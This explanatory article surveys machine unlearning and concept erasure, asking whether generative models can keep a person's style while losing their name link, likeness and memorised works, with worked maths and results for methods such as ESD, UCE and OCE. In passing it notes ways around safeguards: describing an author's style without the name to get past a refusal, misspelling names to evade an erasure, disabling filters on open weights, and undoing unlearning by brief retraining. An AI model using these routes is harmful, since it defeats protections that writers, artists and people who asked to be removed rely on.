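# Can a Model Learn a Person's Style Without Learning the Person?

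## What it means to learn a style and to learn a person

Generative models are programs trained on large collections of existing work to produce text, pictures or sound. Much of that work comes from identifiable people, and a trained model can often write, paint or speak in the style of one of them. Style here means the features that recur across a person's works whatever the subject, such as sentence rhythm, brushwork or intonation. Some of these people object to being imitated, and privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR include a right to erasure. Researchers in machine unlearning therefore try to change trained models so that they behave as if they had never been trained on certain data. Whether they can remove the person and keep the skill depends first on what "the person" means.

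*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares two ways of getting a model to imitate an author's style. The study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, commercial models from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced. The models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 prominent authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. In one condition, the models received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. In the other, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and further trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's passages.

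Writers from leading creative-writing programmes then compared the results with imitations by their own colleagues, without knowing which were which. They strongly preferred the human imitations to those the model produced from prompting alone. After the extra training, their preference reversed, and they had an estimated 74 percent chance of picking the model's excerpt as the closer match to the author's style.

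### Four parts of a person

A model could meet the request with or without a *name link*, an association between a person's name and the style or likeness the model produces. Chakrabarty and colleagues deliberately built in this link by pairing the author's name and an outline with a real passage in every training example. A code word could have replaced the name, though, and a user who pastes in sample pages hardly needs the name. ChatGPT has refused to imitate named authors since July 2026, but a prompt that describes the style without naming the author may still work, as Hajdari reported in *Copyright win* (2026).

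*Likeness* is a person's face or voice, as people or a recognition system judge it. A printed story contains neither. If the user also wants the story read aloud in the novelist's voice, likeness becomes the main issue, regardless of whose prose it is.

*Stored works and facts* are the passages, images or biographical details that a model can reproduce from its training. The 2025 experiment offers some direct evidence that a model can produce a convincing imitation without copying the author's text. The researchers kept the original of each test passage out of the training data and checked that no output repeated the author's text verbatim. The outputs also scored only 0.16 to 0.23 against the originals on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the check covered only those outputs, and a model trained on someone's complete works may still reproduce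 whole paragraphs in response to a different prompt.

The last part is *recognisability*, or whether a reader or a model can tell whose style an output is in. This is the part whose absence is hardest to imagine. Readers in the experiment had an original passage beside them and chose the excerpt that better captured that author's voice, so a high score for style was close to a high score for recognisability. A model could borrow a few of the novelist's habits, such as short sentences and abrupt endings, and produce something that nobody would trace to her, but it is debatable whether that would still count as her style.

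The answer to the title question can differ for each of the four. A company might remove the name link and leave the style intact, or keep both and prevent the model from reciting the books. General writing ability is also separate. In a question-and-answer piece about the experiment, the University of Michigan School of Information distinguished "good writing" from "this author's voice". A model could lose the author's voice and still write well.

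### How the three kinds of model work

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Given the text so far, it assigns every token a probability of coming next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the arithmetic. The model compresses the text so far into a vector $h$, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each token $v$ has a vector $u_v$ of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's score, written $\langle h, u_v \rangle$, and the scores give the probabilities:

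$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{\langle h, u_v \rangle}}{\sum_{w} e^{\langle h, u_w \rangle}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one.

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, a 2020 model, had 175 billion of them. For each batch of real text, training shifts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The weights stay fixed after training. *Activations*, such as $h$, are the intermediate numbers the model computes anew for each input.

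Texts with similar continuations end up with similar vectors $h$, so what the model learns from one passage carries over to passages it wasn't trained on. This is how it can write a new scene in a novelist's rhythm. The training objective depends only on the probability of the next token. It has no term that separates a writer's style from the writer's name, or either of them from a memorised paragraph, so if a model does keep them apart internally, it does so as a side effect of learning to predict tokens.

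The same probabilities can also identify a writer. *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first uses a language model to rewrite texts in a neutral style. It then gives a model one example of a candidate author's text next to its neutral version, and measures how probable the disputed text becomes, given its own neutral version. The predicted author is the candidate whose example raises that probability most. With a model of 8 billion weights, the method named the right author for 89 percent of the texts in one fiction collection, but for only 21 percent in a noisy set of corporate emails. The paper also notes that it is unsettled whether style and content can be fully separated, since several supposedly topic-neutral measures of style vary with topic. Defining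 style as whatever stays constant across subjects is to that extent an idealisation.

Image generators mostly use a different procedure, diffusion. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe it as a process that gradually turns data into noise, together with a learned process that runs the other way. During training, the program mixes a picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

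$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\, \epsilon$$

The number $a_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step $t$ rises, so the picture is almost pure noise at late steps. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and a caption, and learns to predict the noise by reducing the squared error of its prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, so the coarse layout appears before the fine detail. Early diffusion models did this directly on the pixels. Later ones work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands (Shirvani, *Image Generation Models*, 2026).

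A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and the network's noise prediction depends on them at every step. The words "in the style of Van Gogh" shift each small correction towards certain colours and strokes, and this influence is the image model's link between his name and his style.

Voice cloning differs from both in that the person being copied need not appear in the training data. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that a few seconds of speech, supplied at the time of use, can be enough. Designers feed the recording to the model in several ways, two of which *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) supports. In one, the model receives the recording with its transcript and continues with new words, as though the speaker had kept talking. In the other, a separate network condenses the recording into a single vector, which then steers the new speech.

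ZONOS2, a voice model from Zyphra, represents a speaker as a vector, and *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes what goes into it. A network converts a recording of the speaker into 2,048 numbers. These also capture things that nobody wants in the new speech, such as background noise, the exact words spoken and where the pauses fell. A further calculation reduces the vector to 1,024 numbers, keeping the differences between speakers and weakening the differences between recordings of the same speaker. The model places the result at the start of its input and predicts units of sound one after another, much as a language model predicts tokens.

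This filter does not separate likeness from style. Whatever stays constant across a speaker's recordings should pass through it, which could include a habitual drawl as well as the timbre of the voice.

### Embeddings, directions and fine-tuning

The speaker vector is an *embedding*, a vector that represents a whole input, computed so that similar inputs have nearby vectors. Faces, sentences and pictures can have embeddings too, and style embeddings place works by the same maker near one another. To represent a person, Arc2Face, a diffusion model for faces, takes a vector of 512 numbers from a face-recognition network and inserts it into a fixed caption where a description of the person would go, without using a name.

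When inputs are represented as vectors, the difference between two of them is also a vector, with a direction. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SUGAR*, work with a face generator and define a person's identity as the code for their face minus the code for the average face. Researchers apply the same subtraction to a language model's activations. They can average the activations over passages in the novelist's style, subtract the average over other prose, and get a direction that may correspond to her style. Adding this direction to the activations should make the model's outputs more like her writing, and removing it should make them less like it. The subtraction always gives some direction, but that direction may not isolate her style. If all her passages are about the sea, for example, the direction will also reflect that topic.

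*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. The 30 author-specific copies of GPT-4o were made this way, at a median cost of $81 per author, including the cost of generating 100,000 words of raw text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes the effect as a form of "style extraction". Fine-tuning can also be used to remove something a model has learned. In *PIU*, Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026) use it to make Arc2Face lose a chosen face, changing only 4.29 percent of the model's weights.

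### What it would mean to remove someone

Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues distinguish three targets of unlearning. Data unlearning removes particular training examples, such as one of the novelist's books. Concept unlearning suppresses something general, such as an artistic style or violent imagery. Identity unlearning removes an individual. A model like Arc2Face represents that individual as a region in a continuous space of faces, so there is no word to block.

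Removing one target from a model does not remove the others. A model that has lost one of her novels still has her style from the rest. A model may still recite her biography when it no longer writes in her style, or imitate her prose when it can no longer draw her face.

Researchers usually judge an unlearned model by how closely it behaves like one retrained from scratch on the same collection without the data in question. The retrained model cannot have learned anything from the missing items. But ZONOS2 learned from more than 6 million hours of speech, and retraining it after one speaker objected would mean repeating the work on nearly all of it. Nguyen and colleagues call retraining computationally impractical, especially when requests keep arriving. They tested their own method by removing up to 200 faces, which would take 200 full retraining runs if the requests came on different days.

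The reference point is also less exact for a person than for a document. Leaving out the novelist's books is straightforward, but reviewers quote her, admirers imitate her and encyclopaedias summarise her life. A model retrained without the books could still learn a good deal about her style and her life from these other texts. A voice cloner retrained without a speaker's recordings could still copy that speaker once someone supplied a new one.

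A successful removal has to meet three conditions:

- **The person is gone.** The model no longer produces whichever of the four parts the removal was meant to reach.
- **The skill and other people remain.** The model still writes, paints or speaks as well as before, including in the manner of people close to the one removed.
- **The person does not come back.** Rewording the prompt, trying another route into the model or training it briefly on related material does not restore what was lost.

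Current methods build the first two conditions into training and trade them off. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues minimise a sum, $L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{preserve}}$. The first term penalises the model when the removed face does not turn into a chosen substitute, and the second penalises changes to other faces. By default $\lambda$ is 10; a much larger value weakens the removal, and a much smaller one lets other people's faces change. Nguyen and colleagues found that the faces most similar to the removed one degrade most. Both teams also train on variations of the removed person's embedding to help prevent a slightly different input from bringing the face back, but neither objective has a term to prevent later training from doing so.

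There are four competing views on how far a model can learn a style without learning the person. One is that engineers can remove a person from a finished model by editing its weights or activations. Another is that training must put style and person into separate parts of the model, because they are too entangled to separate afterwards. Many companies act on a more practical view, that what a model contains matters little so long as filters and refusals control its output. The most sceptical view is that a distinctive style is enough to identify its owner, so any model that keeps the style also keeps a recognisable person.

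## The view that a person can be cut out of a trained model

Researchers who edit trained models argue that a name in a prompt affects the picture through a small, known part of the network. If they can find the calculation that turns the words "Van Gogh" into thick, swirling strokes, they should be able to change it and leave the rest of the model alone. Most of this work concerns image generators. It began in 2023 with three methods for Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model with public weights, and researchers still compare newer methods with those three.

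The alternatives to editing a trained model have weaknesses. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can switch off a filter that comes with them, and retraining is expensive and may not work well. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Stable Diffusion's developers used 150,000 GPU-hours to train version 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images. On 4,703 test prompts, it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Editing version 1.4 directly, which took only 1,000 short training steps, cut the number to 134. The example involves nudity and an imperfect data filter, so it doesn't prove that editing beats retraining in general.

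### Where a name enters the picture

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the text encoder's vectors, one vector $c$ for each token of the prompt, enter the image network only through its *cross-attention* layers. Each of these layers has two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, that turn every token's vector into a key, $k = W_k c$, and a value, $v = W_v c$. Each region of the unfinished picture supplies a query $q$. The layer compares the query with all the keys, converts the results into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. Leaving out a scaling constant, this is

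$$\text{output} = \sum_i \text{softmax}_i(q \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The keys therefore control how strongly each word affects each region, and the values control what the word contributes there.

Gandikota and colleagues checked this division by mapping what different layers contributed to pictures of a car. Cross-attention's contribution depended on whether the prompt contained the word "car". Self-attention, in which regions of the picture exchange information, helped form the car either way. This is good evidence that the link to a word has an identifiable location. It also suggests that the ability to draw the object lies partly elsewhere, which would help anyone trying to remove a name without removing the skill associated with it.

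### Training the model away from a name

The method from this paper, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the style and no example pictures. It uses two copies of the model, one frozen (with weights $\theta^*$) and one in training (with weights $\theta$). The frozen copy predicts the noise in a half-finished picture twice, once with the name $c$ as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the name's own contribution. The other copy then learns to respond to the name with the unprompted prediction minus a multiple $\eta$ of that contribution:

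$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big]$$

Suppose one entry of the predicted noise is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". The name adds 0.3, so with $\eta = 1$ the new target is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$. ESD trains the model's weights to subtract a multiple of this difference. Image generators normally add a multiple of it to make a picture follow its prompt more closely, a technique called classifier-free guidance.

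The formula comes from a simple aim, which is to make a picture less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Applying Bayes' rule and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives the subtraction above, because a diffusion model's noise prediction corresponds to such a gradient.

ESD has two main versions: ESD-x, which trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which trains only the other layers of the image network. When the researchers erased Van Gogh with ESD-x, his style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles barely changed. ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from images in other artists' styles. They therefore recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which should disappear whether or not the prompt mentions it.

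Removing the link to the painter's name had fairly few side effects, but trying to remove the style itself affected other painters' styles, presumably because they share some of its features.

To test whether people noticed the erasure, the researchers showed 13 participants five real works by an artist and one more image, then asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the extra image. The test covered four living or recent artists, including Kelly McKernan and Thomas Kinkade, and one Japanese series, *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Genuine works averaged 3.85, works by a similar human artist 3.16, and imitations from the unedited model 3.21. Imitations from the model edited with ESD-x averaged 1.12.

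That is close to the lowest possible score, and far below the rating for similar human artists. A model that had never been trained on McKernan's work would probably sometimes produce something a little like it. Subtracting her contribution has a different effect, because it pushes the output away from her work. The prompts for the generated images all named the artist, so the study measured the link between the artist's name and the style, and could not rule out that the style could be recovered another way.

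The multiple $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. In the researchers' tests on erasing nudity, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share removed from 83 to 92 percent, but the drop in accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects grew from 7 to 34 percent.

### Redirecting a name to something ordinary

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make the model produce an *anchor* in place of the erased concept. The anchor is a broader or similar concept that the user chooses. A request for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh should then yield an ordinary painting of olive trees.

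Concept ablation starts with about 200 prompts for paintings and 1,000 pictures that the model generates from them. The researchers then add "in the style of Van Gogh" or similar words to each prompt. With noise added to a picture, the model makes one prediction for the plain prompt $a$ and another for the altered prompt $c$. Training reduces the difference:

$$\big\lVert\, \Phi(x_t, a, t) - \Phi(x_t, c, t) \,\big\rVert$$

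The first prediction is a fixed target, so only the response to Van Gogh's name changes. Another loss term trains the model on the plain prompts as usual, to keep ordinary paintings from changing too. The procedure takes about five minutes per concept.

The researchers also tried pairing Van Gogh prompts with ordinary paintings and training on the pairs in the standard way. This worked more slowly and did more damage to related concepts. Training the model to do badly on the target concept damaged related concepts even more.

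Their comparison of which weights to train shows that an erasure can be tied too closely to the exact spelling of a name. Changing only the name's embedding in the text encoder did slightly less harm to related concepts than changing cross-attention, but the erasure was less robust to small spelling mistakes, so a user who misspelled the name could bypass it by accident.

Kumari and colleagues applied the same procedure to memorised images, redirecting prompts that made the model reproduce a training image. They asked ChatGPT for alternative prompts to use as anchors, but many of these produced the same image. They had to generate more paraphrases, move the ones that reproduced the image most often to the list of prompts to erase, and filter remaining copies out of the training pictures. Evidently, many different prompts can reproduce the same memorised image, and an editor has to find them.

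### Calculating the new weights directly

ESD and concept ablation both approach their goal through many small training steps. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate the new cross-attention matrices in a single operation that takes less than a minute. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) works with three groups of vectors: the names to erase $c_i$, an anchor $a_i$ for each of them, such as "art", and the names to keep $n_j$. With $W_0$ for an old matrix and $W$ for its replacement, the objective is

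$$\min_W \; \sum_i \lVert W c_i - W_0 a_i \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_j \lVert W n_j - W_0 n_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum is small when each erased name gives the output that its anchor used to give. The second is small when each kept name gives the same output as before. Setting the derivative to zero yields the solution:

$$W = \Big(\sum_i W_0 a_i c_i^{T} + \sum_j W_0 n_j n_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_j n_j n_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

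The same calculation works for keys and values. The inverse exists only if the names together cover every dimension of the embedding space, so the researchers add small preservation terms along each axis. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which presents a later method in this family, notes that these terms also help to preserve other concepts. TIME, an earlier method, relied on such terms alone. They resist change equally in all directions and give nobody special protection.

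### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the old weights are the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector as it is. The person to erase is $c = (1, 0)$ and the anchor is $a = (0, 1)$. The smallest change to the weights that sends $c$ to $a$ is

$$W = I + (a - c)\,c^{T}$$

This matrix turns any vector $x$ into $x + (c \cdot x)(a - c)$, where $c \cdot x$ is the dot product. For $c$ itself the dot product is 1, so the result is $a$, as intended. A neighbouring painter at $n = (0.6, 0.8)$ has a dot product of 0.6 with $c$, so the edit moves $n$ by $0.6(a - c)$, to $(0, 1.4)$. That point lies exactly in the anchor's direction, so the edit makes this painter generic too, though nobody asked for their removal.

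A preservation term repairs this. The edit needs a vector that responds to $c$ and ignores $n$. The vector $u = (1, -0.75)$ does so, since $u \cdot c = 1$ and $u \cdot n = 0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. Putting $u$ in place of the last $c$ gives

$$W = I + (a - c)\,u^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now $c$ goes to $(0, 1)$ and $n$ stays at $(0.6, 0.8)$. UCE's formula produces exactly this matrix.

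The repaired edit still moves a second neighbour, $m = (0.8, 0.6)$, to $(0.45, 0.95)$. Adding $m$ to the list of people to keep only partly helps. Because $n$ and $m$ point in different directions, every vector in the plane is a combination of the two, so a matrix that leaves both unchanged must also leave $c$ unchanged. UCE instead minimises the total error, which moves $c$ only about 93 percent of the way to the anchor and also moves $m$ by $0.21(a - c)$ and $n$ by $-0.16(a - c)$.

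The same limit applies in larger spaces. Once the vectors for the people to be kept span the whole space, no linear edit can erase anyone else without changing at least one of those vectors.

### From one artist to a thousand

Stable Diffusion 1.4's text embeddings have 768 dimensions. Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on a list of 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest. A matrix acting on 768-dimensional embeddings generally can't satisfy 1,000 conditions exactly, so their edits were compromises throughout.

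Erasing 100 artists reduced picture quality only slightly, but erasing 500 reduced it much more. The researchers measured quality with FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images for which lower is better. FID was 14.49 before editing, 15.09 after they erased 100 artists, 72.40 after 500, and 85.48 after 1,000. The pictures also matched ordinary prompts less closely. They therefore suggest that a model needs "a critical mass of artists" to keep its general abilities.

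If that were true in general, it would be strong evidence against the editing view, because the skill would partly consist of the people. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) gives a reason to doubt it. Its method, EMCID, changes a few layers of the text encoder so that an artist's name is encoded as "art". The paper reports erasing up to 1,000 artist styles this way, while in its tests UCE corrupted the model after at most 500. UCE's collapse may therefore come from forcing too many changes through the same matrices. However, EMCID leaves the image network alone, so it removes the connection from the names to the styles. The skill of painting in those 1,000 styles could still be in the weights.

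*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes MACE, a 2024 method that combines training with direct calculation. It trains adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and directly edits cross-attention to remove up to 100 concepts. Researchers now use MACE as a standard comparison for methods that erase many people at once.

### Rotating instead of adding

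UCE adds a correction to the old matrix. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, argue that this is the wrong kind of change because it alters the lengths of the matrix's columns and the angles between them, as well as their directions. They tried three changes to the cross-attention matrices while generating a cat. Halving all the weights made almost no difference. Rotating each column separately ruined the picture. Rotating the whole matrix changed what the cat looked like but kept the image coherent. They conclude that directions carry a concept's meaning and that the angles between them support the general ability to make pictures. A test on one animal is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the method's results support it better.

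Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE) multiplies the old matrix by a rotation-like matrix $P$ that keeps all lengths and angles. In its simplest form, the objective resembles UCE's:

$$\min_{P^{T}P = I} \; \sum_i \lVert P W_0 c_i - W_0 a_i \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert P W_0 n_j - W_0 n_j \rVert^2$$

This is the Procrustes problem, which has a known exact solution. The computer builds one matrix from the vectors before and after the desired change, factors it as $U \Sigma V^{T}$ by singular value decomposition, and sets $P = UV^{T}$.

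A rotation still moves neighbours. In the two-dimensional example, the quarter turn that takes $c$ to $a$ also moves $n$ to $(-0.8, 0.6)$. With hundreds of dimensions, a rotation can turn one plane and leave everything perpendicular to it unchanged, but people close to the target still need protection. OCE therefore keeps a list of neighbours and adds a general term computed from the words in a large collection of image captions. When there are many targets, it treats them together as one subspace instead of matching each person to an anchor, because the separate requirements would conflict.

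Sun and colleagues tested OCE on 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws recognisably. They erased 100 and kept the other 100, then used a celebrity-recognition program to check 500 pictures from each group. They ran older methods on the same task:

| Method | Erased celebrities still recognised | Kept celebrities recognised | Time for the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.2% | 97.5% | none |
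| ESD | 18.8% | 24.2% | 1,800 s |
| Concept ablation | 0.8% | 11.1% | 5,400 s |
| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% | 2.1 s |
| MACE | 8.0% | 91.6% | 1,800 s |
| SPEED (2025) | 5.2% | 92.7% | 5.0 s |
| OCE | 3.4% | 94.4% | 4.3 s |

SPEED also calculates its edit directly, but the time given for it leaves out the preprocessing it needs. ESD and concept ablation score low on kept celebrities partly because their designers worked mainly on one concept at a time. The table still shows progress, since an edit that takes a few seconds can stop a model from drawing 100 named people and leave 100 others almost as recognisable as before.

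Two details limit what the test proves. The 100 people whom OCE was set to preserve appear to be the same 100 whom the researchers then checked, so the 94.4 percent does not cover celebrities outside that group. OCE also changes only the key matrices. The person's name loses its usual influence, but the value matrices, which determine what a name contributes to the picture and so help turn it into a face, remain as training left them.

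OCE's advantage is smaller for artistic styles. ESD erased Van Gogh and Monet more thoroughly, while OCE did slightly better on Picasso, as measured by how well pictures still matched a prompt naming the artist. OCE kept ordinary pictures closer to the original model's in all three cases.

### Protecting the idea of a person

Because celebrities are all people, erasing many of them can also weaken a model's ability to draw an ordinary person. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that Stable Diffusion gradually loses this ability as more celebrities are erased. After 30 erasures in one category, several existing methods no longer produced coherent pictures for the prompt "person".

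Their method, SuPLoRA, first has a language model sort the targets into groups under a broader concept, such as "person" or "bird". Each group shares one adapter. During training, a segmentation program marks where the celebrity appears in a picture, and the adapter learns to stop the name from drawing attention to that area. Ordinary diffusion training continues on the rest of the picture.

The adapter changes a layer's output for an input $h$ from $Wh$ to $Wh + ABh$, where $B$ condenses the input to a few numbers and $A$ expands them again. To protect the category "person", Tu and colleagues choose $B$ so that its rows are perpendicular to the main directions of that category's embeddings, and then freeze it. For those embeddings $Bh$ is close to zero, so the adapter adds almost nothing, whatever $A$ learns. The matrix $B$ protects a whole category in the way that the vector $u$ protects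 the neighbour $n$ in the two-dimensional example.

The researchers used SuPLoRA to erase 30 celebrities, 30 kinds of object and four pornographic concepts at once, again from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A recognition program still identified 7.5 percent of the erased celebrities and 83.4 percent of 100 others. With MACE, the figures were 6.3 and 78.5 percent, so it erased slightly better but preserved the other celebrities less well. Pictures for the broader concepts also matched their prompts best with SuPLoRA. Replacing SuPLoRA with a standard adapter lowered recognition of the kept celebrities to 79.1 percent, so the frozen matrix seems to help. The method depends on the targets sharing a clear category, and the researchers expect weaker results where they don't.

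### Video models and newer image models

Erasure in video is harder to judge because there are fewer tests. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) compared erasure methods on two text-to-video models, Wan2.2-5B and the smaller CogVideoX-2B. The researchers asked for videos of Angela Merkel, Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Queen Elizabeth, and used a face-recognition network to score the resemblance. T2VUnlearning, which changes the model's weights, lowered the average score from 0.50 to 0.02 on Wan2.2-5B, but only from 0.46 to 0.21 on CogVideoX-2B.

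The paper's own method, CLEAR, reached 0.02 and 0.18 on the two models. It uses a sparse autoencoder, attached to the text encoder, to subtract the target's features while the model runs, and it leaves the weights unchanged. This is less permanent than a weight edit because anyone who controls the program can detach the autoencoder.

Weight editing worked less well on styles than on faces. When Xie and colleagues tried to erase Van Gogh's style from Wan2.2-5B, T2VUnlearning reduced the measured match with his style only from 0.239 to 0.214, while the match with the requested content dropped from 0.169 to 0.117. CLEAR reduced the style score to 0.107 and kept the content score at 0.152. The two methods removed Rembrandt's style about equally well. Five artists and one model are too few to settle whether styles are generally harder to remove from video models than faces, but the Van Gogh result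 is a reason not to assume that a method that removes faces will also remove styles.

Much of the evidence for still images comes from a single old model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. It was the main model in the ESD experiments, and the 2026 celebrity results for OCE and SuPLoRA also come from it. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) note that most evaluations of methods that retrain part of the model use diffusion models built on the U-Net, the older network design that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses.

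The age of the model matters because the editors' argument depends on knowing where a name enters the model. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from 2024, has no separate cross-attention layers, so Sun and colleagues adapted OCE to edit some of its embedding layers instead. In their sample pictures, Elon Musk's likeness and Van Gogh's style are gone, while Monet's and Picasso's styles remain. They give no recognition rates for celebrities on FLUX, so readers can't compare these results with the figures for the 100 celebrities.

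Kumar and colleagues remove concepts at another point, the narrow layer that carries the encoded prompt toward the image network in FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and a generator called Infinity. They replace that layer with a trained substitute that splits the signal into separate features, then disable the features belonging to a concept. On FLUX, this removed styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than competing methods. The main tests covered styles and objects, so they don't show how well the approach works on a person's face.

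## The view that style and person must be separated during training

Editing a trained model can separate a painter's style from the painter only if the model learned the two separately, and the ordinary training objective does nothing to keep them apart. Some researchers therefore want to separate them during training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for intervening at that stage because a few steps of further training undo current unlearning methods, and because models are not organised in a way that suits precise removal.

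Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested how hard it is to remove memorised text from a trained model. They trained language models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 more repeated 128 times, so that the models would memorise those 100. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then looked for the neurons that held the memorised text and switched them off. One search method removed the random strings very effectively but worked poorly on the ordinary stories. Removing the ordinary stories also did more harm to the models' predictions on new stories.

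The researchers attribute this to the model memorising natural text with the same machinery it uses for language in general. They proved that in a simplified linear network, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, does not reach the solution that stores memorised text separately from general language ability. A novelist's sentences look much more like other prose than like random tokens, so they would probably be hard to separate. However, the experiment tested memorised text, and style could behave differently.

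### Why data alone cannot single out the right factors

Disentanglement means representing separate factors, such as style and identity, in separate parts of a model's internal code. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee that a model will separate such factors, even if it finds a compact code for the data.

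Two numbers are enough to see why. Imagine a program that paints self-portraits from $z_1$, the thickness of the brushstrokes, and $z_2$, the width of the face. Both are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, so zero is average and most values lie between $-2$ and 2. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees to get two new numbers:

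$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Since $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$ and rotation preserves area, the new pair has the same density, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and standard normal. A second program could draw $u_1$ and $u_2$, rotate them back and produce the same portraits with the same frequencies. Someone who sees only the portraits cannot tell which program made them or which pair of numbers is the "real" one.

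The choice matters when someone tries to remove the face. Take a portrait with $z = (1, 2)$, which has fairly thick strokes and a very wide face. Setting $z_2$ to zero gives $(1, 0)$, an average face with the same strokes. In the rotated code, the portrait is $u = (2.12, 0.71)$. Setting $u_2$ to zero and rotating back gives $z = (1.5, 1.5)$, which has thicker strokes and a face that is still wide.

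The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors, provided that they have a probability density. There are always infinitely many ways to recombine them so that every new factor depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same. This is easy to see with normal distributions, which look the same from every angle, but it also holds for distributions without that symmetry, such as uniform ones.

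Locatello and colleagues say disentanglement is still possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit. The model needs built-in assumptions that fit the data.

To test existing assumptions, they trained more than 12,000 small image models with six methods on seven data sets of simple objects. The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of the method's penalty raised this to 59 percent, and the rest came from the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of a training run. Good runs were hard to find without labels. The settings that scored best on one data set and measure matched or beat randomly chosen settings only 54.9 percent of the time on another data set and measure.

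Those models are far smaller than today's image generators, which also learn from captions. Captions are labels, and the theorem doesn't apply to labelled data. But labels help to separate two things only if some examples have one without the other, and the caption "a self-portrait by Van Gogh" covers both his brushwork and his face.

### What paired examples add

Paired examples, like labels, can provide a way around the theorem. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied pairs that agree in some factors and differ in others. They call the shared factors "content" and the varying ones "style", whatever those factors are.

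In the self-portrait example, a pair might have the same brushwork and different faces, such as $z = (1, 2)$ and $z = (1, 0)$. Their rotated codes are $(2.12, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, so both rotated numbers change, and only $z_1$ is the same in both portraits. Enough such pairs rule out the rotated code and identify the brushwork.

A network $g$ can learn this from pairs $(x, \tilde{x})$ by minimising

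$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

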